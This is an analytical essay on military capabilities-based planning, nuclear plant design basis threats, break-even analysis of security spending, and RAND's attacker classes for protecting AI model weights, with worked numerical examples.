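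GAO, the congressional auditing agency, noted in 1995 that Aspin's staff also considered peacekeeping and other smaller operations. But planners soon focused on two wars, an Iraqi invasion of Kuwait and Saudi Arabia and a North Korean invasion of South Korea. A commentator in the Los Angeles Times (1993) had already objected that neither war seemed probable and that Bosnia and Somalia were better examples of future conflicts. Aspin had argued that forces able to fight another Gulf War, or two, would be more than adequate for such conflicts. Cold War planners had made the same assumption about forces built to fight the Soviet Union, a stronger enemy than Iraq or North Korea.

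### How a fixed scenario misleads planners

Davis mainly objected that any single scenario tests some abilities severely and takes others for granted. An enemy needs weeks to assemble a very large army, so a scenario with one also gives the defender weeks of warning. In Kuwait and Korea the United States could also count on prepared bases, stored equipment or strong allies. To be cautious, planners in the 1990s assumed that the Iraqi and North Korean armies were bigger than they were likely to be. This made the scenarios a harder test of the size of US forces but not of their speed. Earlier studies by Davis and his colleagues had found that adding a division or air wing affected the outcome less than the forces that could fight in the first days did.

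The history supports him only in part. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Threats or Capabilities?* (2009), nobody mentioned Iraq when senators and Dick Cheney, the nominee for Secretary of Defense, discussed possible threats at his confirmation hearing in March 1989. Iraq invaded Kuwait the following year. Yet the United States won the Gulf War quickly, with an army that had trained to fight the Soviets in Europe and stealth aircraft whose development had begun in the 1970s. The old assumption held in 1991 but failed in the 2000s, when American troops faced years of guerrilla war in Iraq and Afghanistan that neither standard scenario resembled.

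### The method step by step

In 1990, General Colin Powell, then the top military officer, suggested planning for generic wars rather than named enemies, but Aspin rejected the idea as too abstract. Donald Rumsfeld, who became Secretary of Defense in 2001, revived the idea in the Quadrennial Defense Review, a strategy report that Congress requires every four years. His department submitted it on September 30, 2001, according to GAO. The department reasoned that nobody could know which countries or groups would threaten the United States decades ahead, but planners could anticipate what weapons and tactics an enemy might use. They should therefore focus more on "how an adversary might fight than who the adversary might be".

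That sentence does not tell a planner what to do on Monday morning. Davis defined capabilities-based planning as planning under uncertainty for a wide range of challenges, within a budget that forces choices. His version runs roughly as follows:

1. List many possible conflicts. Davis's list has 15, some with named countries, such as a Chinese attack on Taiwan, and some generic, such as stopping the killing in "the next Kosovo".
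2. Pick out the few demanding missions that recur across them and that the armed services would not prepare for on their own. Davis has seven, including halting an invasion quickly and destroying mobile missile launchers. Air superiority is missing because the Air Force will pursue it without any urging.
3. Choose a measure of success for each mission. For halting an invasion, this could be how far the enemy gets.
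4. Test each possible force under many circumstances, varying the warning, the allies, the enemy's strategy, the terrain, the skill of the troops on both sides and other assumptions.
5. Compare what each option adds with what it costs, across all the missions.

Suppose an army invades a small country, advances 40 kilometers a day, and stops after losing 1,000 vehicles. Each American aircraft destroys four vehicles a day, but the aircraft must first deal with the enemy's air defenses, which takes one day if the defenses are weak and five if they are strong. When the invasion starts, 250 aircraft are in place if the warning was long and 100 if it was short. With short warning and weak defenses, the aircraft spend one day on the defenses and two and a half on the vehicles, so the army advances 140 kilometers.

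For the same price, the planners can buy either better bombs, which would let each aircraft destroy eight vehicles a day, or long-range missiles, which would cut the delay to one day even against strong air defenses.

| Warning | Air defenses | Advance against present force | With better bombs | With long-range missiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Weak | 80 km | 60 km | 80 km |
| Long | Strong | 240 km | 220 km | 80 km |
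| Short | Weak | 140 km | 90 km | 140 km |
| Short | Strong | 300 km | 250 km | 140 km |

If planners considered only one scenario, in which the country is 100 kilometers deep, the warning short and the defenses weak, they would buy the bombs, because the missiles would not help. But if depth, warning and defenses can each take two values, with the country either 100 or 200 kilometers deep, there are eight cases. The present force stops the army inside the country in three of them. Adding the bombs raises this to four, and adding the missiles instead raises it to six. Buying both would stop the army in all eight, at twice the price.

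The count gives all eight cases equal weight, which is a judgment. Planners who thought strong air defenses were very rare would still prefer the bombs, which succeed in all four cases with weak defenses, while the missiles succeed in three of those four.

Davis and his colleagues did a much larger analysis of this kind for wars in the Persian Gulf. They found that aircraft and missiles could stop an invading army within 100 kilometers, about the depth of Kuwait, only if several conditions were met at once. In one successful combination, American forces got past the air defenses within a day, slowed the army to 35 kilometers a day, and had the equivalent of at least 100 F-16 fighters in place at the start. Each of these had to destroy four vehicles a day, and the enemy had to give up after losing 1,000. Davis called the goal feasible but challenging. The analysis also identified useful investments,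 such as smaller bombs that let an aircraft hit more targets per flight and a headquarters set up before the war begins.

Davis illustrated the last step with a scorecard of invented numbers. Each option gets a score out of ten for two kinds of war, for its effect on the health of the force, and for how well it reassures allies and deters enemies. The planner weights the scores, adds them up and compares the total with the cost. In his example, a package of small bombs and an extra squadron of F-22 fighters both score 6.2, but the bombs cost $50 million and the squadron $600 million.

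Someone still has to choose the weights. Davis said that no rigorous method exists for trading one mission against another, and that the analysis was meant to inform a strategic judgment. He also doubted that estimates of each war's likelihood could settle how much to buy, since some wars are unlikely only because the United States is ready to fight them.

### From the idea to a bureaucracy

Rumsfeld wanted capabilities-based planning partly to gain control over the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps. Each service proposed its own equipment, often testing it on scenarios that left out what the other services would contribute. The Defense Department tried to fit the pieces together only at the end, when it drew up the budget. Rumsfeld called the result "a train wreck", according to *Capabilities-Based Planning* (Walker 2005), a study by an Army colonel.

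In 2003 the department introduced the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS) to reverse the order. Planners would first agree on how the services would fight together, then work out what capabilities this required, and finally tell the services to develop them. A council of the services' second-ranking officers, under the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, approved the requirements.

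Rumsfeld issued planning guidance in April of that year to supply the starting point. It directed the military to write concepts for how future forces would operate, beginning with homeland security, strategic deterrence, major combat and stability operations such as fighting insurgents. *Transforming Defense* (Lamb, 2005) reviewed the early results and found that the homeland security drafts had not settled which jobs belonged to the military and which to civilian agencies, so they were little help in judging which capabilities were more valuable.

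American allies were adopting similar methods. According to Walker, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand shared a generic process with the United States through a joint research program. The process tests forces against a wide range of scenarios to find both gaps and excess capability that a government could cut. Colombia adopted a version in 2018. Taliaferro and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses wrote a 2019 guide for foreign governments under a US Defense Department contract. They warn that a country may need a long time just to build the staff, scenarios and habits of cooperation that the method requires.

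### What was new, and what was missing

Michael Fitzsimmons, a defense analyst, argued in 2007 that capabilities-based planning was neither revolutionary nor hollow. He thought the greater variety of missions was new, after decades in which planners had concentrated on the Soviet military, but the principle of judging forces by what they can achieve, rather than by how many ships or divisions they contain, was much older. Walker agrees and gives the example of McNamara's analysts, who in the 1960s compared nuclear forces by the damage the United States would inflict and suffer in several scenarios. McNamara's department therefore used something like capabilities-based planning for nuclear war, while it based most other planning on a fixed Soviet threat.

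Fitzsimmons thought the department had obscured a few sensible principles with slogans. Nobody had issued an official definition of capabilities-based planning, and people used "capability" for an objective such as taking a hill, for the tasks involved, and for the infantry company that would do it. In 2004 the department tried to settle the matter with a definition that included effects, standards, conditions, means, ways and tasks, but Fitzsimmons thought this attempt to save the concept ruined it.

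More fundamentally, Michael Cochrane, who had spent six years as an analyst at the military's Joint Forces Command, objected in *Capability Disillusionment* (2011) that JCIDS told analysts to identify a gap without favoring any particular solution, as if one capability could stand in for another. Nobody had found a common unit for comparing an infantry battalion with an aerial bombardment, so the gap analyses amounted to subjective statements that a commander could not do something. Cochrane thought a commander who needed more of a known weapon should simply ask for it.

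The idea itself has this fault, but only when planners compare different missions. Options for a single mission can often be compared on a common measure, like the kilometers in the example above. As Davis had admitted, no such measure exists across missions, so a planner who must choose between halting invasions and hunting terrorists has to rely on judgment. The department made matters worse by spending time and money on three software tools that were supposed to support such choices rigorously. Cochrane reports that the tools matched command systems to military functions without measuring how well each system performed them.

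Fitzsimmons identified a related difficulty with equipment that serves several purposes. A Predator drone can watch a road, attack a truck and perhaps deter an enemy, and there is no obvious rule for dividing its cost among these missions. A threat-based planner can avoid the question by asking only how many drones the chosen war needs.

### Planning without an opponent

The harshest critics believed capabilities-based planning had replaced strategy. Colonel Michael Pietrucha argued in USNI News in 2015 that it had "effectively preempted strategy development" by giving planners an enemy with weapons but no territory, allies, aims or weaknesses. He contrasted this with the Army's plans of the early 1980s, which were written for a particular enemy on a particular battlefield in central Europe.

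His best example is a short-range stealth fighter, whose value planners can't judge without knowing where the war would be. It could be very useful in Europe, where friendly airfields are plentiful and close to the front. Against China, the distances are so great that he ranked stealth far behind range and payload, and he thought the only practical base was Okinawa, which is within reach of a huge number of Chinese missiles.

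The example counts against planning for a generic enemy, but less clearly against Davis's method. His list included a Chinese attack on Taiwan, and his method requires planners to vary the terrain and the access to bases, so a department that followed it would have found the problem with short-range fighters. The 2001 review was easier to misread because it played down "where a war might occur" as well as who would fight it.

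Pietrucha also blamed the method for failing to deter anyone, and listed al-Qaeda, Russia, Syria and others that had acted aggressively since 2001. This is weak evidence because these governments and armed groups had many reasons for acting, and he could not show that plans naming them as enemies would have stopped them.

Other critics complained that without an opponent nobody could say how large the forces should be. Under the two-war standard, planners could simply add up what each war required. Tony Balasevicius, a Canadian writer on defense, wanted to return to threat-based planning for its clear benchmarks. General James Mattis suggested that the public might be less willing to pay for capabilities than for defense against a threat it could recognize.

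Rumsfeld's review still required forces that could defeat an enemy in one major theater while carrying on decisive operations in another, and it called for no substantial change in the size and shape of the forces, according to a summary by the US government's International Information Programs. The planners had changed how they described future enemies, but they still sized the forces by the number of simultaneous wars they might have to fight. Davis thought that the total size of the forces should depend mainly on how many commitments the country had around the world at once, which is a reasonable basis but harder to explain to Congress than a scenario of two invasions.

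In 2017 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research organization, replied to such critics in *Bad Idea*. The paper calls the contrast between capabilities-based and threat-based planning "largely false", because both methods assess threats and differ only in how many they consider. It argues that nobody still wants to plan for just two wars, and it blames much of the confusion on the "extraordinarily poor description" in the 2001 review. Davis had made nearly the same point in 2002, when he called the comparison a red herring and said he was really objecting to dependence on one or two fixed scenarios. The National Academies' *Naval Analytical Capabilities* (2005) also blames earlier failures more on fixed scenarios than on the use of threats.

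CSIS is right about the definitions, and Pietrucha shows why the argument continued anyway. He wanted the department to study China, Russia, North Korea and Iran in depth. Analysts who study Chinese missile bases have less time for the next Kosovo, and money spent on long-range bombers can't also buy armored trucks. In the essay, the question worth debating is how to divide money between known gaps and dangers that may never appear.

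### The return to named opponents

The Pentagon first retreated from capabilities-based planning during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Supporters of the ground forces said that Rumsfeld had shortchanged soldiers to buy advanced weapons for hypothetical future wars. Ralph Peters, a columnist and retired Army officer, compared this to buying flood insurance for a burning hilltop house. Robert Gates, Rumsfeld's successor, wanted to plan for what he called "real threats, posed by real-world adversaries". By October 2009 his staff was using scenarios about particular countries for the next quadrennial review, and he planned to add about 20,000 soldiers to the Army while limiting the fighter force.

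The shift was still incomplete in 2015, when Pietrucha complained that officials avoided talking in public about fighting China or Russia and spoke instead of a generic enemy with long-range weapons.

The public language changed decisively in the 2018 National Defense Strategy, which ranked competition with China and Russia above terrorism. The 2022 strategy called China the "pacing challenge", meaning the opponent against which the department measures its progress, and treated Russia as an acute threat. The January 2026 strategy puts defending the homeland first and deterring China second, and also names and assesses Russia, Iran and North Korea.

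This change does not prove that Rumsfeld's planners were wrong in 2001. Taliaferro and colleagues say that threat-based planning suits easily recognized threats that one or a few scenarios can describe. By 2018 China fit that description much better than any country had in 2001, because it had a large modern force and a known dispute over Taiwan. But a force designed closely around a war over Taiwan may still be poorly suited to other wars, and a war over Taiwan could itself begin in many ways.

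JCIDS outlasted the language of capabilities-based planning that had produced it. Companies and reformers complained mostly about delay. Inside Government Contracts' *JCIDS Rewired* (2025) describes long written justifications that passed through many layers of approval, and an opinion article in Breaking Defense (2025) says that one document took 800 days. Sankar (2025), a senior executive at the software contractor Palantir, praised two analysts who had advised the new administration to "burn it down". Palantir sells to the Pentagon and benefits from faster buying. Cochrane, writing in 2011 about command and control software, thought that JCIDS had at least tried to become more agile and that the separate system for buying equipment was the ponderous part.

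Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, ordered the end of JCIDS in a memo of August 20, 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform memo* (2025). The published copy of the memo, the Office of the Secretary of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), is dated November 7. It directs the Joint Staff to start dismantling the system at once and to withdraw its manuals within 120 days, by early March 2026. It also directs the council of senior officers to stop approving the services' individual requirements wherever the law allows.

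The council will instead rank the military's "Key Operational Problems" every year, drawing on the National Defense Strategy. A new board will match the top problems with money, some of it from a reserve that the department holds back from the services' budgets. The memo's stated aims are speed, earlier contact with industry and a closer link between needs and budgets. The memo contains no objection to planning around capabilities, and the department will keep its reviews of groups of related capabilities.

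These problems resemble the short list of demanding missions that Davis wanted the Secretary of Defense to concentrate on in 2002. The main difference is that the list now starts from a strategy with named opponents. The department has therefore abandoned JCIDS paperwork more completely than the method JCIDS was supposed to carry out.

Much of what went wrong with JCIDS came from how the Pentagon works. The services develop weapons and write most of the budget, so a joint committee could approve a requirement that no service wanted to pay for. Fitzsimmons had warned in 2007 that these incentives were probably the greatest obstacle, and noted that each service's share of the budget had barely changed in decades, despite very different wars. The joint reserve addresses the funding problem directly, if it is large enough to matter. But as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in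 Move to Speed Weapons Development* points out, the same memo gives the services back the power to set their own requirements after 22 years. Rumsfeld had created JCIDS because he thought services with this power produced forces that did not fit together.

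## Does specifying capabilities remove the need for probabilities?

Pentagon planners who stopped naming an opponent still had to decide how much each kind of war mattered. A nuclear regulator has a similar choice when it writes a design basis threat (DBT). It can always imagine a stronger attacker, with one more person or a larger bomb, so it needs more than knowledge of what attackers can do to decide where to stop.

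### The likelihood inside "reasonable"

Suppose a regulator has records of 200 armed attacks by terrorists and must decide how many attackers a plant should be able to defeat.

| Attackers specified | Past attacks with more attackers | Share of all past attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 | 25% |
| 8 | 10 | 5% |
| 12 | 2 | 1% |

If the regulator specifies eight attackers, it accepts roughly a 5% chance that an attack, if one comes, will involve more people than the plant has prepared for. This is a probability, even if nobody writes it down, but it does not depend on how often attacks occur. A DBT therefore avoids estimating attack frequency, but it still depends on a judgment about which attackers are more likely to come.

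The Nuclear Regulatory Commission made such a judgment when it chose a number of attackers within the range of most known terrorist cells. It also looked at terrorist training manuals and the few attacks on protected sites. The general record of terrorist attacks probably understates the danger, since most past targets were poorly guarded and a group planning to raid a nuclear plant would have reason to bring more people.

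Likelihood also explains why the NRC added truck bombs to the DBT in 1994. A truck bomb had killed 241 American servicemen in Beirut in 1983, but by 1994 there was new evidence that someone would use one in the United States. According to the 2009 opinions of Judges Hall and Thomas, the NRC cited the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, an intrusion at a nuclear plant, and intelligence about conspirators who had shown "the capability and motivation" for a major vehicle bombing. Motivation is part of intent, which a DBT is supposed to leave out.

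A regulator can set some parts of the threat description without judging likelihood. GAO found that NRC staff recommended a boat bomb large enough to do significant damage to a plant's water intake, and reasoned that a larger bomb would add little. Excluding weapons that private guards could not legally match is a decision about who is responsible for defending against them, so it would stand even if attackers often used those weapons.

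Courts have held that "adequate protection" of the public permits some risk, and that the NRC may consider the nature and extent of the risks when it decides what is adequate. But the NRC never has to state how much risk it has accepted. The term "credible" is also unclear, because it can describe an attacker who could carry out an attack or one who might actually try.

The NRC has used this ambiguity to require plants to prepare for terrorists while arguing that attacks were too speculative to include in the environmental reviews it carries out before licensing. A federal appeals court ruled in 2006 that the NRC could not categorically refuse to consider attacks in these reviews. Another court disagreed in 2009, in a case about relicensing New Jersey's Oyster Creek plant, according to Legal Planet's *NEPA and terrorism* (2009).

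The DBT can still be useful. Judging that a raid by eight attackers is more likely than one by twenty is easier than estimating the yearly chance of a raid, and the comparison still holds if the yearly estimate is wrong by a factor of a hundred. But a regulator that makes this comparison should state it so that others can challenge it.

### Attackers just above the specification

A defense built to defeat the specified attacker may fail against a slightly stronger one, as the plant with 240 seconds of delay did when the attackers brought better tools. So effectiveness against the DBT is also a poor guide to spending. Suppose a DBT specifies eight attackers and three sites have the following defenses.

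| Site | Largest group the guards usually stop | Effectiveness against eight attackers | Effectiveness against nine attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Y | 8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Z | 16 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Sites Y and Z look equally safe against the specified attackers, although Z could stop twice as many attackers as Y. If X hires enough guards to stop one more attacker, its effectiveness against the specified attackers rises from 0.1 to 0.9, while Y's would stay the same even if it doubled the number of attackers it can stop.

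The NRC expects that guards would keep fighting a stronger force, though less effectively. This is plausible for a few extra attackers, but less so for a weapon that can pierce the guards' shields. The best evidence would come from mock attacks that exceed the DBT. GAO reported in 2006 that the commissioners had recently approved such exercises, but only for plants that volunteered after clearly winning their first two. The exercises would therefore tend to leave out the plants whose defenses are most likely to collapse.

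### Dividing the money and deciding when to stop

The NRC applies the same DBT to all comparable plants. One commenter on the 2007 rule wanted a separate DBT for each plant, because locations and nearby populations differ, but the NRC refused. A uniform standard is simple and fair to operators, but it doesn't help a government decide which plant should get extra federal protection. In 2005 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) began separate reviews of nuclear plants, partly to inform that decision. *Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection* (McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy, 2007) includes an estimate of threat likelihood in its method for dividing money among sites.

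Using likelihood badly can be as misleading as leaving it out. In *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (2011), the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart describe a DHS scoring system that often added up to 80 points for a target's vulnerability and consequences to up to 20 for the likelihood of attack. A target that nobody would ever attack could score 80, while one that terrorists were certain to attack could score far less. Multiplying the factors would have given the first target a risk of zero.

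Officials can also keep adding each new kind of attack to a specification, and the method gives them no way to tell when the next addition costs more than it is worth. Security costs at US nuclear weapons sites rose unsustainably after September 11, and by 2011, according to the National Research Council, the Department of Energy had issued a Graded Security Protection policy to address some of the sites' security problems.

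The specification alone could not show whether the extra protection was worth its cost. The rising costs may have been justified, because theft of a nuclear weapon could do enormous harm.

### Break-even analysis

Break-even analysis offers a partial stopping rule. The formula gives the frequency of attempted attacks at which a measure pays for itself:

Break-even frequency = yearly cost ÷ (reduction in the chance of success × loss from a successful attack)

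Suppose a measure costs $50 million a year and cuts an attack's chance of success from 100% to 50%, and a successful attack would cause a loss of $100 billion. The break-even frequency is $50 million ÷ (0.5 × $100 billion), or 0.001 attempted attacks a year. The measure pays for itself if someone attempts such an attack at least once every 1,000 years on average.

A measure's benefit depends on how well existing defenses already work. If they stop 80% of attempts, halving the attacker's remaining chance of success lowers it by only 0.1, from 0.2 to 0.1. The same measure is then justified only if attempts occur at least once every 200 years on average. An operator can estimate these chances of success from its tests and mock attacks, so specifying the adversary provides much of the formula's input.

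The threshold is most useful when it falls outside the range of serious estimates. If experts' estimates run from one attempt in 10,000 years to one in 100, they will disagree about whether a measure with a threshold of one in 1,000 is worthwhile. They should all accept a measure with the same effect that costs $1 million a year, since one attempt in 50,000 years is enough to justify it, and reject one that costs $2 billion a year, which would require an attempt every 25 years.

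The formula can also show what judgment a DBT implies. Suppose that preparing every American plant for twelve attackers instead of eight would cost $300 million a year and cut the chance that a group of nine to twelve succeeds from 0.9 to 0.1. With the same $100 billion loss, the change pays for itself if such a group attacks some plant at least once in about 270 years. A regulator that keeps the number at eight must think that such attacks are rarer, that the loss would be smaller, or that somebody else should stop them. The NRC could not legally use this calculation to set adequate protection, because the calculation includes cost. It did, however, analyze the costs and benefits of the vehicle barriers it required in 1994 as a measure beyond adequate protection.

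Someone still has to put a value on lives, lost territory and public fear, and to decide whether the real frequency is above the threshold. The formula also leaves out any effect a security measure has on the number of attempts, so it undervalues measures that deter attackers and overvalues those that send them to another target.

### Whether 1,667 attacks is the right test

Mueller and Stewart applied this method to the increase in US homeland security spending after September 11, which they put at $75 billion a year ($50 billion federal, $15 billion for intelligence, and $10 billion state and local). They assumed that older security measures and a more alert public had cut the risk by 50%, and that the new spending cut it by a further 45%. They also assumed that a typical attack would cause $100 million in losses, roughly what the failed car bomb in Times Square in 2010 might have caused.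 Dividing $75 billion by 0.45 × $100 million gives 1,667 attacks a year, or more than four a day.

They describe this as the number of otherwise successful attacks that the spending would have to deter, prevent, foil or protect against, which overstates the task. Under their assumptions, the new spending stops only 45% of the attacks, or 750, and 750 attacks at $100 million each add up to $75 billion. The corrected figure is still about two attacks a day.

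| Loss from each attack | Otherwise successful attacks needed, according to Mueller and Stewart | Attacks the new spending itself must stop |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million (Times Square) | 1,667 a year | 750 a year |
| $5 billion (upper estimate for the 2005 London bombings) | 33 a year | 15 a year |
| $200 billion (September 11) | About 1 a year | 1 in 2.7 years |
| $5 trillion (nuclear bomb in central New York) | 1 in 30 years | 1 in 67 years |

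Several of their assumptions favor the spending. A 45% cut in risk is generous, and the $75 billion leaves out private security, airport delays and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. The choice of a typical attack counts against it, because most of the expected loss may come from rare disasters. Their table also considers one size of attack at a time, although the same spending might reduce the risk of attacks of every size.

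Adding the attack sizes together changes the result. Suppose that without any protection there would be one London-sized attack a year, a 10% yearly chance of another September 11 and a 1% yearly chance of the nuclear attack. By their formula, the spending would be worth about $34 billion a year, less than half its cost. If the yearly chance of the nuclear attack were 3%, the spending would be worth about $79 billion a year and would pay for itself. Thirty years without a nuclear attack could easily happen in either case, since the chance of that is 74% if the yearly risk is 1% and 40% if it is 3%.

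Mueller and Stewart have a good answer to this. Anyone who fears a nuclear attack that much should spend the money on preventing nuclear terrorism, but most of the new spending went toward protecting against much smaller attacks.

Mueller and Stewart anticipate the objection that attacks are rare because security works. They reply that the measures would have to be preventing more than 3,000 deaths a year for terrorism to approach the level of risk that regulators usually call unacceptable. They argue that all the plots exposed in the United States since September 11 would together have killed far fewer, even if every one had succeeded. This isn't conclusive, because security may also have discouraged plots before anyone formed them. But there is nothing close to evidence of two prevented attacks a day, so their case against the overall increase is strong if the attacks are small. It doesn't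 show which individual measures were wasteful, and they accept that some may have been worth the cost.

They also ask why the government could not estimate likelihood when insurers did. In 2009 the median premium for terrorism insurance on a $303 million property was $9,541, which implies a yearly chance of attack below 1 in 30,000. This evidence is weakened by the government's promise to help insurers with terrorism losses, which may have kept premiums low.

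### Ranking attacks by difficulty

Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, which does security research for the US government, tried to compare sites without estimating attack likelihood. *Risk-based cost-benefit analysis for security assessment problems*, by Wyss, Clem and colleagues, proposed measuring how hard it would be for an attacker to succeed. *Risk-Informed Management of Enterprise Security*, by Durán, Wyss and colleagues (2013), explains how the method works.

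The analyst starts with an attack that would probably succeed against a particular site, then assesses what it would require of the attacker. The analyst scores each of twelve factors from 0, for something most people could manage, to 4, for something that would typically take elite forces or a state's support.

| Preparing the attack | Carrying it out |
|---|---|
| Number of outside attackers | Ingenuity |
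| Their training and expertise | Ability to notice and use a brief weakness |
| Support from a wider organization | Need to stay hidden |
| Difficulty of getting the tools | Commitment of the outsiders and the risks they run |
| Number of insiders | Commitment of the insiders and the risks they run |
| Security controls on those insiders | Complexity of the operation |

The overall difficulty is the square root of the sum of the squared scores. An attack that scores 3 on two factors and 1 on four others has a difficulty of √22, or about 4.7. The formula treats one score of 4 as equal to four scores of 2, which is a judgment about what attackers find hard. The paper does not test the formula against real attacks.

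A manager responsible for several sites finds the easiest successful attack at each one and spends first where that attack is easiest. In the earlier example, the manager would spend on site Y before site Z, because an attacker needs a larger group to defeat Z. When the possible harm differs, the manager looks for attacks that are both easy and very damaging. Blocking an attack that would kill 100 people achieves little if an easier one that would kill 1,000 is still possible.

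Durán and colleagues tried the method on a generic small reactor, using 14 attack scenarios. Attacks that melted the core were generally very difficult because the attackers had to disable several systems. One was only moderately difficult, and a simple change to the reactor building would have fixed that weakness. Attacks that only damaged property and stopped the plant from operating were much easier. The method can therefore help a designer find a cheap improvement without anyone estimating how often terrorists attack reactors.

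A manager still has to consider likelihood when deciding whether the easiest attack is difficult enough. Wyss (2022), in *Risk Informed Management of Enterprise Security*, asks whether it is difficult enough to deter "the adversaries we are concerned about", and choosing those adversaries requires a view of who might attack. Durán and colleagues also allow a manager to improve a low-ranked site if credible attackers are known to be targeting it. Wyss explicitly accepts considering likelihood for short-term security, where intelligence about a planned attack should decide where guards go. He rejects attack probabilities for long-term planning because they can change overnight, while the difficulty of an attack changes more slowly.

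### Grading protection by consequence

The Department of Energy's method is simpler. It requires stronger protection where a successful attack would do more harm. Its officials told GAO that the theft or detonation of a nuclear weapon would have consequences "orders of magnitude" greater than sabotage of a reactor, so weapons sites must prepare for stronger attackers.

Large differences in consequence make precise likelihoods less important. If an attack on one site would do 1,000 times as much harm as an attack on another, equally vulnerable site, the first has the greater risk unless attackers are at least 1,000 times as likely to choose the second. Attackers who want to do as much harm as possible would probably prefer the first. If the consequences differ only by a factor of two, a modest difference in likelihood could change which site has the greater risk.

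Grading is rarely based on harm alone. The NRC says its rules for research reactors account for both the possible release of radiation and how attractive the fuel is as a target, and attractiveness is a judgment about likelihood. Grading also ranks sites without showing how much more to spend on the top one.

### Which decisions need an attack likelihood

The need for an attack likelihood depends on the decision.

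| Decision | Information it requires |
|---|---|
| Whether a site meets its specification | Conditional probability of success |
| Which of two measures to buy for one site, against one kind of attacker | Conditional probability of success with each measure, and cost |
| How strong an attacker to specify | Which kinds of attacker are more likely, and who else could stop the rest |
| Which of several similar sites to improve first | Difficulty of the easiest attack at each, and any sign that attackers prefer one |
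| How to divide money among very different dangers | Relative likelihoods, unless the consequences differ by much more than the likelihoods could |
| Where to send extra guards after a warning | Attack likelihood over the next days or weeks |
| How much to spend in total | Attack likelihood, or a judgment that it is above the break-even frequency |

An operator can make the first two decisions without estimating how often attacks happen. A regulator choosing the specification must compare attackers, but can often do so without estimating a yearly attack rate. A government setting the total budget needs that rate, because the same defense may be worth its cost if an attack comes once in 100 years but not if one comes once in a million years.

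## How are attackers specified for protecting model weights?

AI laboratories have no design basis threat (DBT) that specifies how strong a thief they must stop. The usual terms for attackers and defenses come from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), which defines five classes of attacker (OC1 to OC5) and five matching security levels (SL1 to SL5). The report also lists 38 routes to the weights and estimates each class's chance of success on each one.

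They concentrated on the weights because a thief who has them avoids most of the cost of making the model. Training GPT-4, a leading model in 2023, reportedly cost $78 million in computing, while running such a model cost less than half a cent per 750 words or so. Weights are also easier to guard than most of a laboratory's secrets because they fill terabytes of storage and most employees can use a model without being able to copy it.

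### Five classes of attacker

| Class | People | Time | Budget for the operation | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional skill | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure, or an employee's access |
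| OC4 | 100, including spies and specialists in physical break-ins | A year | Up to $10 million | State powers, such as tapping communications networks |
| OC5 | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

Unlike the public text of the American DBT, these descriptions state how many attackers there are and how much money and time they have. They describe operations rather than organizations, since the same intelligence service might spend a few weeks probing one company and several years on another.

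The budgets can be misleading because they cover only one operation. RAND gives the example of a browser flaw that might cost $500,000 to find or buy. A state that already has the flaw can use it again for much less, so an attack's market price is a poor guide to who can afford it.

The insider in OC3 fits the scale awkwardly, because a senior researcher who wants to steal weights has far less money and hacking skill than a criminal gang but already has inside access. Nevo and colleagues group the two because defending against either costs about the same, although the defenses only partly overlap.

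The classes don't specify how likely an attack is, but a laboratory needs some view of that likelihood to choose among them. According to RAND, the most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations. A laboratory therefore needs to prepare for OC5 only if it thinks its weights could be among the few things a major power wants most.

### What the success estimates mean

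The 38 routes range from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, spies who apply for jobs, and armed break-ins. Nevo and colleagues found successful real attacks that used most of them. They interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, asked them for estimates, showed them the tentative results, and held workshops to debate the scores. The published scores are rounded judgments of the group's central opinion, and each represents a range of probabilities.

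One route is to find and exploit a "zero-day", a software flaw that the maker doesn't yet know about. An amateur with a few days has less than a 20% chance of success. A lone professional with a few weeks has a 20% to 40% chance, and ten professionals with several months have a 60% to 80% chance. Both classes of state operation have a chance above 80%. Other routes are practical only for more capable attackers.

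| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and using a zero-day | Under 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Bribing or recruiting an employee | Under 20% | Under 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Getting into a network with no outside connection | Under 20% | Under 20% | 20–40% | 20–40% | 60–80% |
| Armed break-in | Under 20% | Under 20% | Under 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% |
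| Military takeover | Under 20% | Under 20% | Under 20% | Under 20% | 20–40% |

Each chance in the table is for one operation against an average technology company with ordinary commercial security, unless the route itself involves beating a particular defense. Success means getting closer to the weights, not necessarily stealing them, so the table doesn't directly give the chance of losing the weights. For example, if a theft takes three independent steps, each with a 70% chance, the whole theft has a 34% chance. If the thieves have two independent 70% routes for every step, each step succeeds 91% of the time and the theft 75% of the time.

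The figures also assume that somebody attempts the attack. RAND does not estimate how often each class attacks AI laboratories, but notes that the chance of a successful attack is higher if many attempts are likely. It assigns a defense against a route to the lowest security level whose attackers score above the bottom band, so it treats any chance up to 20% as too small to require that defense. If 20 groups each had an independent 15% chance, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 96%. The real chance would be lower, because a defense that stops one group tends to stop similar ones. Even so, a low score for a common kind of attacker is less reassuring than the same score for a rare one.

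The estimates also reflect intent, because the experts had to consider whether attackers would be willing to use a route, given its cost and risk. This probably helps explain why even the most capable states score only 20% to 40% for a military takeover, which would be an act of war.

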